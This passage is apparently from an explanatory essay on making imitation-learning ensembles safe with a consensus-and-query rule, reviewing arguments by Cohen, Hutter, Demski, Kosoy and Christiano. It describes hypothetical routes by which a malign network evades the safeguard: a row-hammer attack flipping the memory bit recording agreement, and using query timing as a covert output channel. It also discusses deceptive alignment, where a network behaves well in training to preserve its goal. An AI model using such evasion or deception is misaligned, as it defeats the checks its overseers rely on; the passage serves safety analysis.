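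Her argument makes it plausible that the information is there, but nobody in the debate had a method for extracting it. Demski was willing to think of one large network as containing many hypotheses, and asked how anyone would check whether they agreed. Cohen said his work left the problem of extracting diverse models from a single one to experts on neural networks. He thought ten hours of failed attempts would be far too few to justify giving up on it. Demski said people he knew had spent much longer on the consensus approach and concluded that it led nowhere.

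### Harm done by running a hypothesis

A network can affect the world without predicting anything, because running it draws current, heats a chip and reads memory. Suppose one of the plant's 100 networks uses a row-hammer attack to flip the bit in memory that records whether the networks agree. The learner would then open the valve, even though the other 99 networks honestly predicted that it would stay shut.

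More networks make this attack more likely, because a single malign network can corrupt the memory, even though a single honest one is enough to block a bad prediction. If each network has an independent 1% chance of being able and disposed to corrupt the memory, the risk is 1% with one network and 63% with 100. A lower α has the same disadvantage in a learner with a list of hypotheses, since it protects the true hypothesis's place by running more of the others.

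Kosoy suggested homomorphic encryption as a defence, with the operators decrypting only the final prediction. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted data are, and the values it stores look random, so a hypothesis can't control which memory cells the computer reads or what pattern it writes to them. A hypothesis can still affect the prediction, but the consensus rule can deal with that. The main obstacle is speed, because calculations on encrypted data typically take thousands of times as long or more, and the system already has to run 100 networks.

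An ordinary network has less control over the hardware than an arbitrary program does, because it performs much the same multiplications for every input. A network has more control if different inputs pass through different parts of it, or if it can write and run code.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a reason to think such attacks are unlikely. They imagine that a goal-directed part has developed inside an imitator because it helps with prediction. This part has never seen its actions affect anything outside the calculation, so the simplest account that fits all its experience is that they have effects only inside. It may understand a great deal about the Earth, but to plan an attack it would also need a model of how each possible action would change a particular computer there, and it has no evidence for that extra complication. It would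 therefore have no reason to look for a way out, and engineers build computers so that one is unlikely to appear by accident.

This argument is persuasive about a part whose only job is to improve the next prediction. Encryption would hinder both that part and Xu's simulated beings, but the argument is less persuasive about the beings, who are supposed to work out by reasoning alone that they are running on somebody else's computer.

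The consensus rule also doesn't stop a malign hypothesis from influencing when a query happens. Demski thought a clever enough malign hypothesis could use this timing as an output channel, which worried him more than the computation needed to run many networks. Cohen replied that a malign hypothesis can choose one moment to force a query and is then discarded. Choosing one step out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information. Cohen doubted that such a short message could do great harm, and suggested adding a one-in-a-million chance of a query at every step. The limit is looser with trained networks, because a learner that tolerates ordinary errors lets the same network choose several moments.

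### Whether trained imitators would be malign

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, even without consensus or queries as safeguards. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly. The argument covers only extinction, not lesser harms such as a burst tank. By itself, it doesn't rule out a malign network that imitates perfectly until it deviates, so they also rebut six arguments for how an imitator could go wrong.

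One of these concerns deceptive alignment, described by Hubinger and others in 2019, where a network behaves well in training so that its parameters, and with them its goal, survive until it can act freely. Cohen and Hutter point out that a network imitating a human in this way needs one part that works out what the human would do and another that decides whether to pass that answer on. The deciding part always passes the answer on during training, so training that favours simple networks should replace it with a fixed "yes". The deciding part can't protect itself, because having only one acceptable choice gives it no way to control how training adjusts its many parameters.

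They call this "not a knockdown argument", since it depends on how the network is built and becomes harder to make when the two parts share parameters. But it bears on the probability of a shared malign cause, the one number in the table that extra networks can't reduce. The argument is right or wrong about all 100 networks together. If it is right, training erodes the deceptive parts in every one of them, and that probability falls.

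Cohen and Hutter also return to Christiano's argument that simulated beings might save bits by concentrating on worlds where important decisions happen. They reply that an honest hypothesis can make the same saving by specifying that the data come from an important and exploitable world, without including the beings who are supposed to have chosen it. They consider this much simpler than a hypothesis that includes the beings and their plan. Their reply removes the malign hypothesis's advantage if "important and exploitable world" can be defined directly in few bits. There is reason to doubt that it can. As Christiano pointed out earlier, part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole, and the beings might arrive at the definition by reasoning that nobody has to write down.

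This all applies to networks trained only to imitate. Cohen and Hutter regard agents trained to pursue long-term goals as far more dangerous. The distinction matters for an ensemble too, because designers may want their networks to keep improving after they have learned all they can from the operator. Suppose the plant's managers begin to reward all 100 networks for increasing output. The reward is then a shared cause of the networks' behavior, and if they agree to open the valve, it may be because each has found that this raises output.
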